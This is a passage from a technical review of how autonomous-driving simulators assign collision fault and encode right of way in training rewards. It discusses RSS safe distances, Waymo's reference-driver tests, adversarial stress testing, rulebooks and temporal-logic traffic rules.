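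The agreement in the last row depends on which way the parked car faces. If the parked car faces the moving car or stands across its path, PHASE counts neither car as behind the other, so it penalizes the parked car too. The error is worse when a car reverses into the front of a parked car, because PHASE then counts the parked car as the one behind and gives it the whole penalty.

If "in front" refers to the way a car faces, the shorter NAVSIM version assigns no fault when a reversing car hits a parked one, because the parked car isn't moving and the reversing car has hit something behind it. This matters more for self-play than for human drivers. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive there in reverse, and their simulator lets cars move backwards.

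### How much the rule changes a result

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues report both the share of test runs with any collision and the share with an at-fault one. They trained a driver by self-play on 50,000 maps, without human data, and tested it among cars that follow IDM, the fixed car-following formula. They ran each of the 200 most interactive scenes in their test set ten times. The driver collided in 7.6% of all runs and was at fault in 3.8% of all runs.

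Some of the other half may well be failures to give way by the trained driver. The IDM cars follow a set path along the lane and adjust their speed to the car ahead. If the trained driver pulls out across that path, an IDM car may hit it in the side, and the shorter NAVSIM version will then record no fault, as in the red-light crash. Some of the collisions that are counted as the driver's fault may also have been unavoidable, so the true share of collisions that the driver caused could be higher or lower than 3.8%.

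The choice of metric can also change which driver looks better. The table shows results from two of the paper's tests. SMART is a model trained to imitate recorded traffic.

| Test | Driver | Any collision | At-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random scenes, replayed human traffic | Self-play, no human data | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| | Self-play with 10 minutes of human data | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| | SMART, trained on 52 days of human data | 4.4% | 1.6% |
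| 200 interactive scenes, IDM traffic | Self-play on 10,000 maps, no human data | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| | Self-play on 50,000 maps, no human data | 7.6% | 3.8% |

In the random scenes, the driver without human data had the fewest collisions of the three drivers but the most at-fault collisions. In the interactive scenes, training on more maps lowered the collision rate but raised the at-fault rate. The margins of error on the self-play figures are around half a percentage point, so the smaller differences could be noise.

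A plausible reason for the pattern in the random scenes is that drivers trained with human data are slower, taking 64 steps on average to finish an episode against 38 for those trained without it. Replayed traffic doesn't brake for a slow car, so a slower driver is more likely to be hit from behind, and the fault rule rightly excludes those crashes from the at-fault count. With more human data, the two metrics no longer conflict. The self-play driver trained with 30 minutes of it had a collision rate of 2.0% and an at-fault rate of 0.7%, both lower than those of the driver trained without human data.

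The rule also determines which crashes enter the paper's analysis of severity, because that analysis covers only at-fault collisions. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues estimated how much each impact changed the car's velocity. The change exceeded 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, in 23.3% of the 213 at-fault collisions by the driver without human data and 2.0% of the 62 by the driver with human data. If a driver pulled out and was hit hard in the door, neither figure would include the crash, although side impacts at junctions can be among the most dangerous.

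### Does charging only the car at fault help training?

PHASE's rule affects what the drivers learn, while the benchmark rules affect a score after training has finished. Qiu and colleagues report that PHASE's rule was important for both stability and performance.

Qiu and colleagues trained PHASE entirely on synthetic scenes laid out on 22 stretches of American highway, then tested it on the 512 German motorway scenes mentioned earlier, from the exiD dataset. Each scene lasts ten seconds and contains at least one lane change. PHASE succeeded 96.3% of the time, meaning it reached the goal without causing a collision with another vehicle. A car that someone else ran into could still succeed, so the test, like the training, involves a judgement about fault.

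For comparison, they trained drivers on the same synthetic scenes with the earlier self-play method of Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, which penalizes every car in a collision. Those drivers succeeded 26.6% of the time, or 43.7% when they used PHASE's neural network. The gap between the two methods can't show which cars should be penalized, because the methods also differ in their other rewards, training schedules and learning algorithms.

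Researchers usually separate such effects by ablation, which means removing one component and retraining the system. Qiu and colleagues published three ablations for PHASE, but none removes the fault rule. Success fell to 91.9% with the standard training algorithm, to 87.3% without a correction that stops crowded scenes from dominating the training, and to 83.9% without the reward and traffic schedules.

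The claim that the rule matters therefore rests on the team's experience during development. It is believable for motorways, because a car hit from behind often had little chance to prevent the crash. Penalising that car teaches it little about its own driving and may teach it to flee from traffic behind. But PHASE's rule also lets a car that cuts in escape the penalty, and without the ablation we can't tell how much harm this does. A direct test would retrain PHASE with a penalty for every car in a collision, change nothing else, and count all collisions as well as at-fault ones.

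## Deciding fault from how each car drove before contact

A fault rule can distinguish a car that cut in from one that followed too closely if it considers how each car drove in the seconds before contact. The rule then needs a standard for judging that driving. One such standard, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, specifies safe distances and required reactions. Waymo instead simulates an attentive driver in the same situation and checks whether that driver would have crashed.

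*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS is meant as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal requirement to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. No driver can guarantee never to be in a crash, since a car hemmed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. RSS therefore sets out what drivers may reasonably assume about each other and how they must respond when a situation becomes dangerous. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, describes it as more a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than a guide to driving safely. A simulator can check these conditions easily because it knows every car's position and speed.

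### The safe distance

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap between the rear car's front bumper and the front car's rear bumper is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car. The response time is ρ (rho), and a is the most the rear car may accelerate during it. After that, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least b. B is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

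The formula describes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes at B, while the rear car speeds up until its response time is over and then brakes only at b. The gap is safe if both cars can stop without touching.

Suppose both cars are moving at 20 m/s, the response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s. It needs another 60.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25, or 56.5 metres.

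RSS calculates a safe sideways distance in a similar way, assuming that both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways. With a response time of 1 second, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s², a car drifting at 0.5 m/s towards a neighbour driving straight needs a gap of about one metre, plus a small margin.

### Who failed to respond

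A situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. A crash can only happen in a dangerous situation, so a simulator can work back from the crash to the moment the danger began. The proper response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last.

If one car was already behind the other and the gap became too short, the rear car must brake at b or harder once its response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than B. If the cars were side by side and one drifted towards the other, both must stop moving sideways towards each other. A car that breaks its constraints is responsible for the crash, and both cars can be.

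Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no two cars collide if every car responds properly, so a crash means that at least one car did not. The safe distance leaves just enough room for a proper response that begins when the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verified the model's safety in a formal logic, assuming the cars start a safe distance apart.

Each car applies the rules to each of its neighbours separately and obeys the strictest constraint. A scene with 64 cars has 2,016 pairs to check at every step, and the simulator has to record when each dangerous situation began. This is much more work than examining one snapshot per crash, although most pairs are too far apart to matter.

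These rules have uses besides deciding fault. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) also describes a car whose usual driving software hands control to a simpler program when the RSS condition fails, and takes it back once the car is safe again.

### The cut-in and other crashes

In the cut-in that snapshot rules judge badly, car i is driving straight at 20 m/s when car j, doing 15 m/s in the next lane, pulls in two metres ahead of it. With the same parameters as before, the safe distance at these speeds is 67.4 metres, so the gap was already too short lengthwise and only the sideways distance kept the situation safe. The danger began when j drifted too close sideways, so the proper response was for j to stop drifting. Because it kept going, j is responsible, whether i hits it during the lane change or half a second later.

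If j pulls in 80 metres ahead of i, the sideways distance becomes unsafe while the lengthwise gap is still safe. The danger begins only when i catches up, and the proper response then is for i to brake. If i fails to brake and hits j, i is responsible.

When car j breaks its constraints, for example by cutting in recklessly, RSS still requires car i to avoid the crash if it can do so without breaking its own constraints towards other cars. If i has room to brake and doesn't, both cars are responsible.

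RSS also assigns fault better in two other crashes from the previous section. When two cars meet head-on, both must brake, and the designer can require the car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder. If only one brakes as required, only the other is responsible. When a car reverses into a parked one, only the reversing car is responsible. At junctions, RSS also accounts for which route has priority.

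A hidden obstacle can cause a crash for which neither colliding vehicle is responsible. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following car can't swerve and hits the vehicle. It broke no rule, because it was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance from anything ahead. The car in front broke a rule but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is unclear here, so a simulator that penalizes only responsible parties would need an extra rule for such crashes.

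### Comparing the car with an attentive driver

The reference-driver test reruns the scene from the start of the conflict with a model of a good human driver controlling the car. If the model avoids the crash, the car should have avoided it too.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a reference driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". NIEON is always sober and watching the hazard, which no real driver manages all the time. Its response time comes from data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road, and is shorter when a surprising event unfolds quickly. Waymo can make the test stricter by shortening the response time, and requires faster responses in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in conflicts with vehicles.

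Response time is hard to measure in real traffic because there is often no clear moment at which to start the clock, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains. For example, a car that slowly drifts out of its lane becomes a hazard gradually. The NIEON model therefore treats a response as the result of a driver revising expectations after surprising evidence.

In the cut-in, suppose the reference driver takes 1 second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², while j continues at 15 m/s. The gap shrinks by 5 metres before braking starts and by another 1.8 before the speeds match, so the reference driver would avoid the crash only if j pulled in more than 6.8 metres ahead. Under this test, i is not at fault when j pulls in two metres ahead, which agrees with RSS. At 20 metres i is at fault, though under RSS j is also responsible for cutting in too close.

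Kusano and colleagues designed their test to judge new software over many scenarios. In each group of similar conflicts, the Waymo car must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON. The test would be harsher if applied to individual crashes, because NIEON tries braking, swerving left and swerving right in every scene and keeps the best result, while a real driver has to choose without knowing how each option would turn out.

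The comparison covers only the response to a conflict that someone else started. Waymo explains that NIEON, the reference driver, inherits the tested car's behaviour up to the start of the conflict. If the car approached a crossing too fast, NIEON does too, and may also crash. A fault rule based on NIEON could therefore clear a car whose mistake was its speed.

NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% in reconstructions of fatal crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Kusano and colleagues cite this as evidence that the model sets a high standard. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) again used NIEON to judge how well Waymo's cars would respond in reconstructed fatal collisions.

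Waymo (2026) has since introduced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with TU Delft. ReD uses active inference, a theory in which drivers continually predict what will happen and act to bring about the outcomes they prefer. Waymo describes ReD as more realistic than its earlier models, but it is also setting the standard for its own cars. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), a paper from the same collaboration, discloses that Waymo employed four of its authors and funded part of the research at Delft.

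Regulators are adopting a similar standard. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Manufacturers must show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

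Under a simpler method, which needs no driver model, a crash is avoidable if the car could have prevented it by braking within a set limit. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) uses a limit of 7.06 m/s². In one of its tests, a driving system called Universe crashed in 6 of 216 runs. Preventing those crashes would have required braking of between 5.56 and 6.07 m/s², so they count as avoidable. The system did not brake in any of the six runs.

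### Rewarding other road users for causing crashes

Fault conditions are especially useful in adversarial testing, where a learning program controls the surrounding road users and is rewarded when the tested car fails. Without a fault condition, the program tends to find crashes that the tested car could not have avoided, because running into a car is easy. The car's developers learn little from such crashes about what to fix.

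*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) added RSS to a method that searches for a system's most likely failures. The test car used the IDM car-following formula as it approached a crosswalk. The adversary controlled a pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. At every step, it lost more points for less likely actions, which steered it towards plausible failures. A collision brought no further penalty, but if time ran out without one, the adversary lost 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian.

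In the RSS version, a collision counted only if the car had responded improperly in more than a set fraction of the time steps. The fraction of steps with improper responses also replaced the distance in the final penalty, because a car that responds improperly more often should be closer to a crash. As printed, the formula subtracts more points from the adversary the more often the car responded improperly. This would push the search in the wrong direction, so the sign is presumably a mistake.

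Corso and colleagues trained an adversary with each reward, sampled 1,000 sequences of its actions and examined the collisions. With the plain reward, the tested car was not at fault in the most common type of crash. In one example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car while the car was slowing down. With the RSS reward, the car drove improperly in every crash, and for more than 25% of the time steps in most of them. In one of these crashes, sensor errors caused the car to drive straight into a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

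The new reward required some improper driving, so it was bound to appear in these crashes. The more useful finding is that the search could still find crashes under this stricter condition. The test used a single car with a simple driving formula and a single pedestrian, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work in dense traffic.

Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded adversaries when the tested car failed, either by having an accident or by arriving very late. To discourage pointless crashes, Wachi also gave each adversary a personal reward for staying close to a set path and reaching its destination quickly. An adversary that rammed the tested car would lose some of this personal reward.

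When several adversaries are present, it may be unclear which of them made the tested car fail. Wachi's program re-runs the scene with one adversary at a time, then with pairs, to find the smallest group that still causes the failure. It rewards only those adversaries, mostly for actions they took close to the tested car. It also stores the rare failures separately so that training includes enough of them.

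Wachi tested the method on a simulated two-lane coastal road, with 1,000 episodes for each type of adversary. These are the failure rates with one adversary:

| What the adversary earned reward for | Tested car failed | Adversary failed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own driving only | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| The tested car's failure only | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Both, without the other techniques | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both, with the full method | 78.1% | 2.8% |

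With the full method, the adversary caused most of the failures that a pure attacker could, while rarely failing itself. With two adversaries, the tested car failed in 84.5% of episodes. It is hard to explain why adding the step that identifies the responsible adversary raised the tested car's failure rate from 42.3% to 65.6% even when there was only one adversary to identify. Some of that gain may be chance variation between training runs.

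The low failure rate for adversaries doesn't show that the tested car was at fault, because Wachi's method doesn't test whether the car could have avoided failing. In one example, the tested car hits a rock without the adversary touching anything. The crash could be due to a weakness in the car's software, but the figures would be the same if the adversary had forced the car off the road.

A more recent reward has no fault test either. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) gave an adversary on a simulated highway 1 point if only the tested car crashed, 0.5 if both crashed and −1 if only the adversary crashed. An adversary that can ram the tested car at will can always get 0.5 points. If a failed attempt scores 0, trying to make the tested car crash alone scores higher on average only when it works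 more than half the time.

The same team then trained a new driver against these adversaries, and it lasted longer and earned more reward in adversarial traffic. They say its collision penalty applies when it could have avoided the crash by braking or changing lanes, but their formula subtracts 1 point for any collision. The new driver may therefore also have been penalized for crashes it could not have prevented.

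### When the parameters decide the verdict

The main objection to RSS is that its parameters can determine who is at fault. The table shows how the safe distance for two cars at 20 m/s changes with these parameters.

| Parameters | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| The values used above | 56.5 m |
| Response time of 0.5 seconds | 40.4 m |
| Rear car must brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4 | 26.3 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 81.5 m |
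| The values Corso and colleagues used | 0 m |

Suppose a car pulls in 40 metres ahead of another at the same speed, then brakes hard, and the rear car reacts too late and hits it. With the original values, the front car cut in too close and is responsible. If the rear car must brake at 8 m/s², the cut-in was safe and only the rear car is responsible.

Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car had no built-in delay, and they assumed that both parties brake equally hard. These assumptions made sense for their test with a pedestrian, but in ordinary traffic they would let cars drive bumper to bumper at any speed. Corso and colleagues warn that industrial users should choose the values carefully because they affect which failures the search finds.

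Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set the parameters, with different values for human and automated drivers and for wet or icy roads. That would make the verdicts predictable, though regulators would still have to decide how much caution to demand. In a simulator the designer decides, and can apply several sets of values to the same crashes to see which verdicts change. If the rule is part of a training reward, cars will probably learn to cut in as closely as the parameters allow.

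Another objection is that drivers don't know how hard the car in front can brake. If it brakes harder than B, the guarantee against collisions fails and the front car has broken its constraint, even if it was braking for a child. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty but argue that a very high value for B would make traffic impossible, because every driver would have to treat the car in front as stationary. That would require a gap of 45 metres at 30 m/s, even with strong braking of 10 m/s² and no delay, and they note that motorway drivers often keep much less.

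This objection is weaker in simulation. The designer sets the braking limit of every simulated car and can use the same limit in the formula, so no car can brake harder than the formula's limit.

Reference-driver tests also depend on their settings. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that parts of NIEON rely on expert judgement, but defend it as a fair standard because people reasonably expect drivers to be sober and attentive. That expectation doesn't specify how quickly such a driver should react or how hard they should brake. Lowering the braking limit from 7.06 to 5.5 m/s² would change all six crashes in the 2026 assessment from avoidable to unavoidable.

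## Writing right of way into the reward

With a collision penalty, cars learn about priority only from crashes, even when the rule for assigning fault takes priority into account. Many cars that fail to give way don't crash, because the other driver brakes. If one failure in 200 ended in a crash, a 1-point crash penalty would lower the average return from failing to give way by only 0.005 points. Designers who want a stronger signal can tell each car who has priority, penalize the violation itself, or rank traffic rules above speed and comfort.

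### Telling each car who outranks it

Capasso, Maramotti and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built priority into both the cars' observations and their crash penalties. Every car at the three simulated junctions was learning. The smallest junction held up to three cars, and the largest, with two lanes on each approach, held up to eight. The simulator randomly gave each approach a stop sign, a give-way sign or no sign.

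Each car receives an overhead view of the 50 by 50 metres around it. The simulator uses the signs and the rule of priority to the right to work out which other cars have right of way over it, then draws those cars in black and the rest in white. The network only has to learn how to behave towards black and white cars, without deriving the priority rule itself.

Steering has a separate reward. For acceleration and braking, the reward at each step is

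0.005 · v/u + e

where v is the car's speed, u is its target speed and e is zero until the episode ends. The final value of e depends on how it ends:

- +1 if the car reaches the far side;
- −0.5 if it hits a white car;
- −1 if it hits a black car;
- −1 if it runs out of time.

Both cars lose points in a crash, but the one without priority loses twice as many. Only priority determines which car gets the larger penalty. Suppose a car without priority enters an empty junction and has almost left it when a car with priority, which had plenty of time to brake, drives into it. The car that was hit still loses more points.

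The difference in penalties has a fairly small effect on how much risk a car should take. Reaching the far side earns about 1 point. Including that lost point, a crash lowers the reward by about 2 points for the car that must give way and 1.5 for the car with priority. If waiting would lower the reward by 0.1 points, the car that must give way should go first only when the chance of a crash is below 5%, and the car with priority only when it is below 6.7%.

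The colours probably matter more, because they give both cars the same information about who should go first. The unequal penalties then favour the legal order over its reverse. Capasso and colleagues call their reward essential, but they don't report a run with coloured cars and equal penalties, which would show how much each part contributes.

More than 97% of cars reached the far side at every junction and with every type of sign. Cars could do this without respecting priority, so the team ran a separate test of 9,000 episodes per junction. All the cars set off together at the same speed, and an episode counted as a violation if any car crossed before one that had priority over it.

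| Junction | Most cars at once | Pairs of cars | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 3 | 98.5% |
| Medium | 4 | 6 | 99.0% |
| Large | 8 | 28 | 86.3% |

Capasso and colleagues attribute the lower figure at the large junction to its extra space, which lets cars risk going first. The counting method probably contributes too, because one violation counts against the whole episode and eight cars form many more pairs. The violation rate per pair is about 0.5% at both the small and the large junction. This comparison is rough because the paths of many pairs never cross.

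The team also put a trained car among recorded traffic at four real junctions, where it succeeded in more than 99% of 2,702 runs. The recorded cars couldn't react to it, so the simulator always gave it the lowest priority. The test therefore covered whether the car gave way, but not whether it went first when it had right of way.

Later self-play systems trained on far more roads, but some omitted right of way from the reward, including the system by Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, which used a flat scheme.

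### Penalizing the violation itself

A designer can also penalize a car for breaking a traffic rule whether or not anyone crashes. Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020), in *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, tried this with 40 cars on a small network of one-way roads. The reward at each step was

v/50 − b₁ − b₂ − b₃

where v is the car's speed, 50 is the maximum speed, and each b is 1 while the car is breaking a particular rule and 0 otherwise. The rules prohibit:

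- driving faster than 10 in a junction or just before one;
- following another car too closely to stop in time;
- staying out of the right-hand lane when it is free.

A crash carries no separate penalty, but the crashed cars stop and earn nothing for a while. At a junction, a car earns 1 − 1 = 0 points per step at full speed and 0.2 at speed 10, so it earns more by slowing down.

Drivers trained with these rules crashed less and drove more slowly than drivers trained without them. As the number of cars rose from 10 to 80, collisions kept increasing among drivers trained without the rules but stayed much lower among those trained with them. The safer driving led to congestion, and beyond a certain density, adding more drivers trained with the rules no longer increased the total distance travelled.

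The experiment compared all three rules with none, so it can't show which rule made the difference. The printed formula for following distance also multiplies the square of the speed by twice the braking rate instead of dividing by it. As written, it penalizes any car going faster than about 3.3, even on an empty road. This is presumably a misprint, but if the simulator used the same formula, this effective speed limit could explain much of the result.

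None of these rules determines which car goes first. The junction rule only slows all cars down, which gives them more time to avoid each other.

In the more recent Tartu study, Sisask and colleagues penalized red-light violations directly. Touching a stop line while the light is red costs a car up to 1 point, even at an empty junction. At the maximum, this equals the reward for four waypoints, which are about five seconds apart. No light in training stays red for more than ten seconds, so waiting costs a car about two waypoints, or 0.5 points. A car with a low coefficient can therefore gain by running a long red light, but one at the maximum shouldn't. (Some cars avoided the penalty by driving round the line.)

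Checking for a red-light violation requires only the position of one car and the state of the light. A stop sign is almost as easy to check, because the car must stop at the line. But the Tartu map doesn't distinguish between stop signs and give-way signs. Since give-way signs are much more common there, Sisask and colleagues treated all these lines as give-way lines and didn't penalize cars for crossing them without stopping. Such a penalty would have taught cars to stop at every line, even with nobody coming.

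The effect showed up in CARLA, which does require cars to halt at stop signs. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, there was no other vehicle the car needed to respond to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation. Without a penalty for failing to stop at the line, the cars had mostly learned to stop for traffic and ignore the sign.

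### Ranking the rules

A reward that adds up penalties also sets how much of one penalty equals another. For example, running one red light might count the same as 20 seconds of delay. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by ranking the rules.

In a rulebook, each rule is a function that measures how badly a possible outcome violates that rule, with zero meaning full compliance. For a speed limit, this could be the time spent above the limit, so a car that has to speed will do so as briefly as possible. If the rules form a single ranked list, the planning software compares two outcomes on the highest-ranked rule first and moves to the next only if they tie. A faster trip therefore cannot make up for a worse violation of a higher-ranked safety rule.

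Censi and colleagues used this to give fault its own rank. In their test, a car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in its lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car can't avoid a crash because it would need 12.9 metres to stop, even at its maximum braking of 3.5 m/s².

When a vehicle comes the wrong way down the car's lane, a planner with one rule for all collisions swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more distance to brake and lowers the impact speed. If avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, the planner stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle.

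The second choice avoids blame but causes a harder impact. A training reward with the same ranking could teach cars to choose a severe crash that is someone else's fault over a mild one that is their own. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their example hierarchy and argue that, after a public debate, regulators should rank the rules on safety and liability. The company's software used about 15 rules at the time, and the team estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

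Rulebooks suit a planner that compares whole paths. Reinforcement learning usually needs a single number at each step, so a designer who wants to preserve the ranking must choose weights so that penalties for breaking lower rules never add up to more than the penalty for breaking a higher one. If breaking a minor rule can subtract 1 point at each of 300 steps, breaking the rule above it must subtract more than 300 points. Penalties that large bring back the problem of agents learning to stand still early in training.

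### A yielding rule in temporal logic

Each violation also needs a precise definition. Giving way involves the order and timing of events, so researchers have used temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, at some point or within a set period. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated motorway rules from German traffic law, an international convention and court decisions. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff then did the same for junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They note that mistakes over priority caused 17.6% of car accidents in Germany in 2019, slightly more than following too closely.

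Their method assigns each car a priority value based on the sign it faces and the direction it is going:

| Sign facing the car | Going straight on | Turning |
|---|---|---|
| Priority road | 5 | 4 |
| No sign, or priority to the right | 3 | 3 |
| Give way | 2 | 2 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 |
| Green arrow allowing a right turn on red | – | 0 |

The car with the higher value has right of way. Extra signs change the values where a priority road bends. At a junction without signs, the values are equal and traffic from the right goes first. If cars arrive from every direction at once, each has to wait for the one on its right, so the rule doesn't determine who goes first. Capasso and colleagues excluded junctions with the same sign on every approach for this reason.

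Here is a simplified yielding rule in this kind of notation, with an invented time limit. For a car called ego and any other car o whose path crosses its own:

G( outranks(o, ego) ∧ F[0, 3 s] in_crossing(o) ⇒ ¬ in_crossing(ego) )

G means "at every moment" and F[0, 3 s] means "at some moment in the next three seconds". The symbols ∧, ⇒ and ¬ mean "and", "implies" and "not". The crossing is the area where the two paths overlap. In words, if o has priority and will be in the crossing within three seconds, ego must not be in it.

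Suppose o is on a priority road, 30 metres from the crossing at 15 m/s, and ego pulls out from a give-way sign. If o keeps going, it arrives two seconds later and the rule registers a violation. But if o brakes hard and reaches the crossing long after ego has left, the rule registers nothing, even though ego failed to give way. In this form, the rule misses the violation whenever the other driver prevents the crash by waiting.

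The obvious fix is to use the time o would have arrived had it kept its speed. This detects the hard braking if ego enters before o slows down. It fails if o slows down early because it expects ego to push in, which cars might learn to do in self-play. It also wrongly puts ego at fault if o was going to stop for some other reason. To judge such cases correctly, the simulator would have to estimate what o would have done without ego there.

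Even when a rule is well defined, knowing only whether it was broken gives a learning car little guidance. Some versions of temporal logic therefore also measure by how much a car keeps or breaks the rule. If the rule requires a gap of 50 metres, a car that keeps 42 would score −8, and one that keeps 55 would score +5.

*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) used these scores as a training reward. Its rulebook ranks three German motorway rules, from highest to lowest priority: keeping a safe following distance, obeying no-overtaking signs and not driving faster than traffic to the left. A network learns to predict future scores, and ordinary planning software uses the predictions to choose among possible paths. The predictions matter because a planner that looks two seconds ahead usually can't prevent a violation due in 2.1 seconds.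 For example, a car overtaking a long truck may see a no-overtaking sign too late to get back into the right-hand lane.

Huang and colleagues report that their system anticipated and prevented such violations in recorded German motorway scenes. Their distance rule takes some account of fault by allowing a car a set time to restore the gap after another car cuts in. But none of the three rules covers giving way at a junction.

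*Let Hybrid A* Path Planner Obey Traffic Rules* (2024) also defines a driving reward with temporal logic, but uses a simpler form called linear temporal logic. Maierhofer and colleagues point out that this form can't express a duration, so it can't directly specify "within three seconds".

### Waiting for priority to emerge

All of these methods require someone to write down the rules. Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, proposed letting the rules emerge instead. Their cars earned 1 point for arriving and lost 1 for hitting another car or leaving the road. Smaller penalties discouraged slow progress and jerky driving. Both cars in a crash received the same penalty, whoever caused it.

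At a junction with traffic signals, each car received the signal's state as one of three numbers but was not told which number meant red. The cars learned to use the signals, and obeyed them more often when there were more cars and when their sensors were less reliable. A car that could see clearly had less reason to rely on the signal, because it could sometimes cross safely against it.

Pal and colleagues matched the numbers to colours only after training, by watching how the cars behaved. The cars had learned a shared meaning for each number, but nothing in the experiment favoured the human one. In another test, on a one-way highway, the faster cars ended up on the right and the slower ones on the left, the reverse of what is usual in countries that drive on the right.

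The study also reports that cars respected right of way 85% of the time, but it defines right of way as first come, first served, so a car violates it by leaving the junction before another car that arrived earlier. Some of that 85% would occur without any convention, because cars that arrive earlier tend to leave earlier anyway, and the study gives no baseline for comparison. Under this definition, cars on a main road would also commit a violation by passing a car that arrived earlier and is correctly waiting at a give-way sign.

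Pal and colleagues acknowledge that road conventions are partly arbitrary, since driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does it. Their results support the idea that cars trained together will develop conventions, but provide little evidence about whether those conventions will match the law.

### Who gave way in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues tested this directly in 2026 with a driver with 57 simulated years of experience on the streets of Tartu. They built 63 scenes in which one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road, behind a stop line. The cars would have collided if both had kept their speed. The same network drove both cars, with its penalty coefficients at the most careful setting.

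There were no collisions. The main-road car gave way to the side-road car in 59% of the scenes, and the side-road car gave way in the other 41%. If both cars had been equally likely to give way, a split at least that far in favour of the side road would have come up about one time in ten, so the test shows no clear preference for either road.

The researchers then hid the stop lines from the cars and ran the scenes again. The outcome changed in only one scene, where the side-road car went first when it could see the line and gave way when it couldn't. The cars were evidently using something other than the stop lines to decide who went first, such as their speeds or the angle between their paths, but the researchers didn't identify what it was.

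The collision penalty can't correct this because any consistent rule for yielding avoids the crash. It couldn't determine who waits in the two-car crossing for the same reason. If every car follows "main road first", "side road first" or even "the car further north goes first", no car crashes or receives the penalty, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

The rest of the reward can still favour one convention. Stopping a fast car wastes more time than stopping a slow one, so a reward for progress might lead cars to yield to the main road where its traffic is faster. In these scenes, where the cars started from matched positions and had to adjust to each other, any such effect was too weak to produce the legal order reliably.

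A private right-of-way convention works as long as every driver is a copy of the same network, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait. In CARLA, where other programs drive the surrounding traffic, two of the Tartu driver's 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on others' cooperation among the driver's main weaknesses.

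Pedestrians are a clearer case, because the driver can't negotiate with them in the same way. In 39% of 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped to let the person cross. The reward doesn't encourage this, since a person waiting at the roadside is not in the car's path and driving past doesn't lower the reward.

When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped in 14% of the scenes, passed behind the person in 71%, and drove across in front of them in the other 15%. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, for a total of 85%. The higher figure makes sense because a moving pedestrian can end up in front of the car and cause a collision.

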